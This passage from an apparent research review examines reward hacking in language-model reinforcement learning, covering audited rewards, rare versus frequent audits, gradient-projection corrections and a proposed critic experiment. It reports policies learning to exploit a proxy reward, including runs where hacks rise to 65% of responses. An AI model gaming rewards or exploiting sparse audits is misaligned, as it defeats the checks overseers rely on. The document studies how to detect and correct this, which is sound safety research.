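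Answers cut off at the token limit complicate the accuracy comparison. Models trained on the audited reward reached the 2,048-token limit on 3% to 14% of test answers, compared with under 2% for the low-pass models. Among finished answers alone, the low-pass models were still 4.5 to 5.9 points more accurate. When Li and colleagues let the unfinished answers continue to 4,096 tokens, only 9 of 1,779 were correct. The first seed of the group-level correction was an exception. Almost a quarter of its answers had no readable result, and the rest were more accurate than the low-pass model's. Allowing more tokens produced almost no additional correct answers for this seed either, so the overall gap remained.

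The evidence is limited to two environments, small models, short runs and at most three seeds. In LeetCode, the group-level correction matched the low-pass design in accuracy, but accuracy barely moved even when hacking was widespread, so the test could hardly have detected a loss. Audits were also far from rare, at a rate of 28%. The factor (1−p)/p in the audit noise is 2.6 at that rate, but 49 at a rate of 2%.

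### Rare severe audits and frequent mild ones

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested audit rates as low as 2%. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps of 512 responses, with a small reward model as the proxy and the average of two stronger ones as the true reward. An audited response got its true reward, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. The fine was larger at lower audit rates, which kept the expected fine constant. Two other language models then compared the trained policy's responses with those of the starting policy.

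| Audit rate | Fine multiplier | Audits per run | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 66.6 |
| 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2 |
| 5% | 20 | 15,400 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4 |
| 100% | None | 307,200 | 75.7 |

The paper concludes that frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, and attributes part of the difference to variance. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits, so a few fined responses dominated some updates.

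That conclusion holds at an equal expected fine, but not at an equal number of audits. The 20% runs used ten times as many audits as the 2% runs. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by 0.10 points at 2%, 0.28 at 5% and 0.08 at 20%. These ratios are rough, because the gain at 2% is no larger than the variation between seeds, but they give no evidence that each audit improves the win rate less when audits are rare. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that precision depends mainly on the number of audits.

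### Correcting the gradient directly

Moya and colleagues instead apply the audits to the gradient. They start by extending the result that a monitor restricted to the proxy's verdicts can't detect hacks. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hacked" in any labelling of the accepted responses leaves the proxy's verdicts unchanged, so training proceeds the same way under both labellings. An update that removes hacks under one labelling removes correct responses under the other. Therefore, no method that uses only the proxy's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses.

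Audits break the tie. Let g be the gradient of the probability that the proxy accepts a response, and h the gradient of the probability of a hack. If the proxy never rejects a correct response, the gradient of correctness is g − h. The audited reward follows g − h on average. But g − h can also lower acceptance for a while. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that lies along g:

h⊥ = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g
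update = g − λh⊥

Here λ is the strength of the correction and has nothing to do with GAE. Since h⊥ is at right angles to g, the correction leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged to first order, and every hack it removes is replaced by a correct response. Hacks become rarer if

λ‖h⊥‖² > g·h

that is, if the correction outweighs the push that the proxy reward gives to hacks. The theorem assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and audits that cover every hack. Partial audits can be enough if the estimated direction stays close to the true one, although a single batch may still point the wrong way. In the running example the proxy accepts everything, so g is zero and the projection changes nothing.

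The first tests used small one-step problems with exact gradients, so there was no audit noise. The projected correction reduced hacks and increased correct responses throughout, while the unprojected correction at first reduced both hacks and correct responses. In the digit-replacement task described at the start, a model with half a billion parameters trained for 20 rounds of 16 responses. The starting policy was correct 30.5% of the time on test prompts, and ordinary GRPO reduced that to 2.2%. The table gives the percentage correct with audits.

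| Share of accepted responses audited | Unprojected | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.4 | 97.2 |
| 50% | 97.2 | 93.9 |
| 25% | 96.1 | 95.2 |

The projection made learning faster but didn't improve the final result. After five rounds with full audits, the projected version was 85% correct on a separate set of prompts, while the unprojected version was 66% correct. At a 25% audit rate, the projected version needed only 72 audits per run.

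The code in these runs rescaled each correction to roughly the length of the optimizer's own step, so a rare audit couldn't cause an outsized update. The runs therefore don't test the effect of such spikes, and the rescaling also made the correction biased.

The method did much worse in Countdown-Code. The original version collapsed the policy in one step, so Li and colleagues adapted it to their optimizer. In single runs at a 28% audit rate, hacks rose to 65% of responses with the projection and fell only to 15% without it. Li and colleagues note that the policy still receives the full proxy reward for every hack, so each GRPO step reinforces hacking.

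### The missing critic experiment

Searches of papers since mid-2025 found no run that trains a critic on inverse-probability audit rewards. The nearest evidence comes from *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026), which trained PPO with a critic in a simulated trading game that has a known solution. Multiplying every reward by 100 lowered the critic's explained variance from 0.93 to 0.42 and reduced the payoff in every seed. Large targets can therefore damage a critic and its policy even when the best strategy is unchanged, but the experiment didn't test large targets that are also rare.

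Countdown-Code would be a good place to fill the gap. Its trusted check costs almost nothing, so researchers could label every response for measurement while letting the training see only the audited ones. The main comparisons would be these:

| Policy's reward | Baseline or critic target | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| True | Critic on true rewards | Whether a critic helps in this task at all |
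| Audited | Critic on true rewards | The effect of audit noise on the policy alone |
| Audited | Critic on audited rewards | The added harm from spikes in the critic's targets |
| Audited | Critic on unscaled verdicts | Whether removing the spikes repairs it |
| Audited | Group mean or batch mean | Whether the critic is worth having |

The two critics trained on true rewards would use far more labels than the audit budget allows, so they would serve only as diagnostic controls. Each critic should run with λ = 1, λ = 0.95 and a length-adaptive λ in between. At λ = 1, the critic and the batch mean should perform about equally, unless the critic overreacts to spikes. At λ = 0.95, a much worse result is mathematically possible, in which the critic overvalues a new hack and the policy update reinforces it. If that happened with audited targets but not with true ones, the cause would be the critic's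 training data.

The audit rate should vary too, for example between 28%, 10% and 2%, with the same total number of audits. At 2%, matching the existing runs' roughly 1,400 audits would take about 14 times as many responses. Making each batch 14 times larger would keep the number of training steps at 40. One existing run took about two hours on one GPU, so a 2% run would take about 28 hours, plus time for the critic. Any audits used to pretrain the critic or tune its settings should count towards the total number of audits.

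Three seeds would probably be too few to detect a 2-point difference in accuracy. In Li and colleagues' comparison of the low-pass design with the audited reward, the accuracy gap had a standard deviation of about 3 points between seeds, so detecting a difference that small at two standard errors takes about nine pairs of runs.
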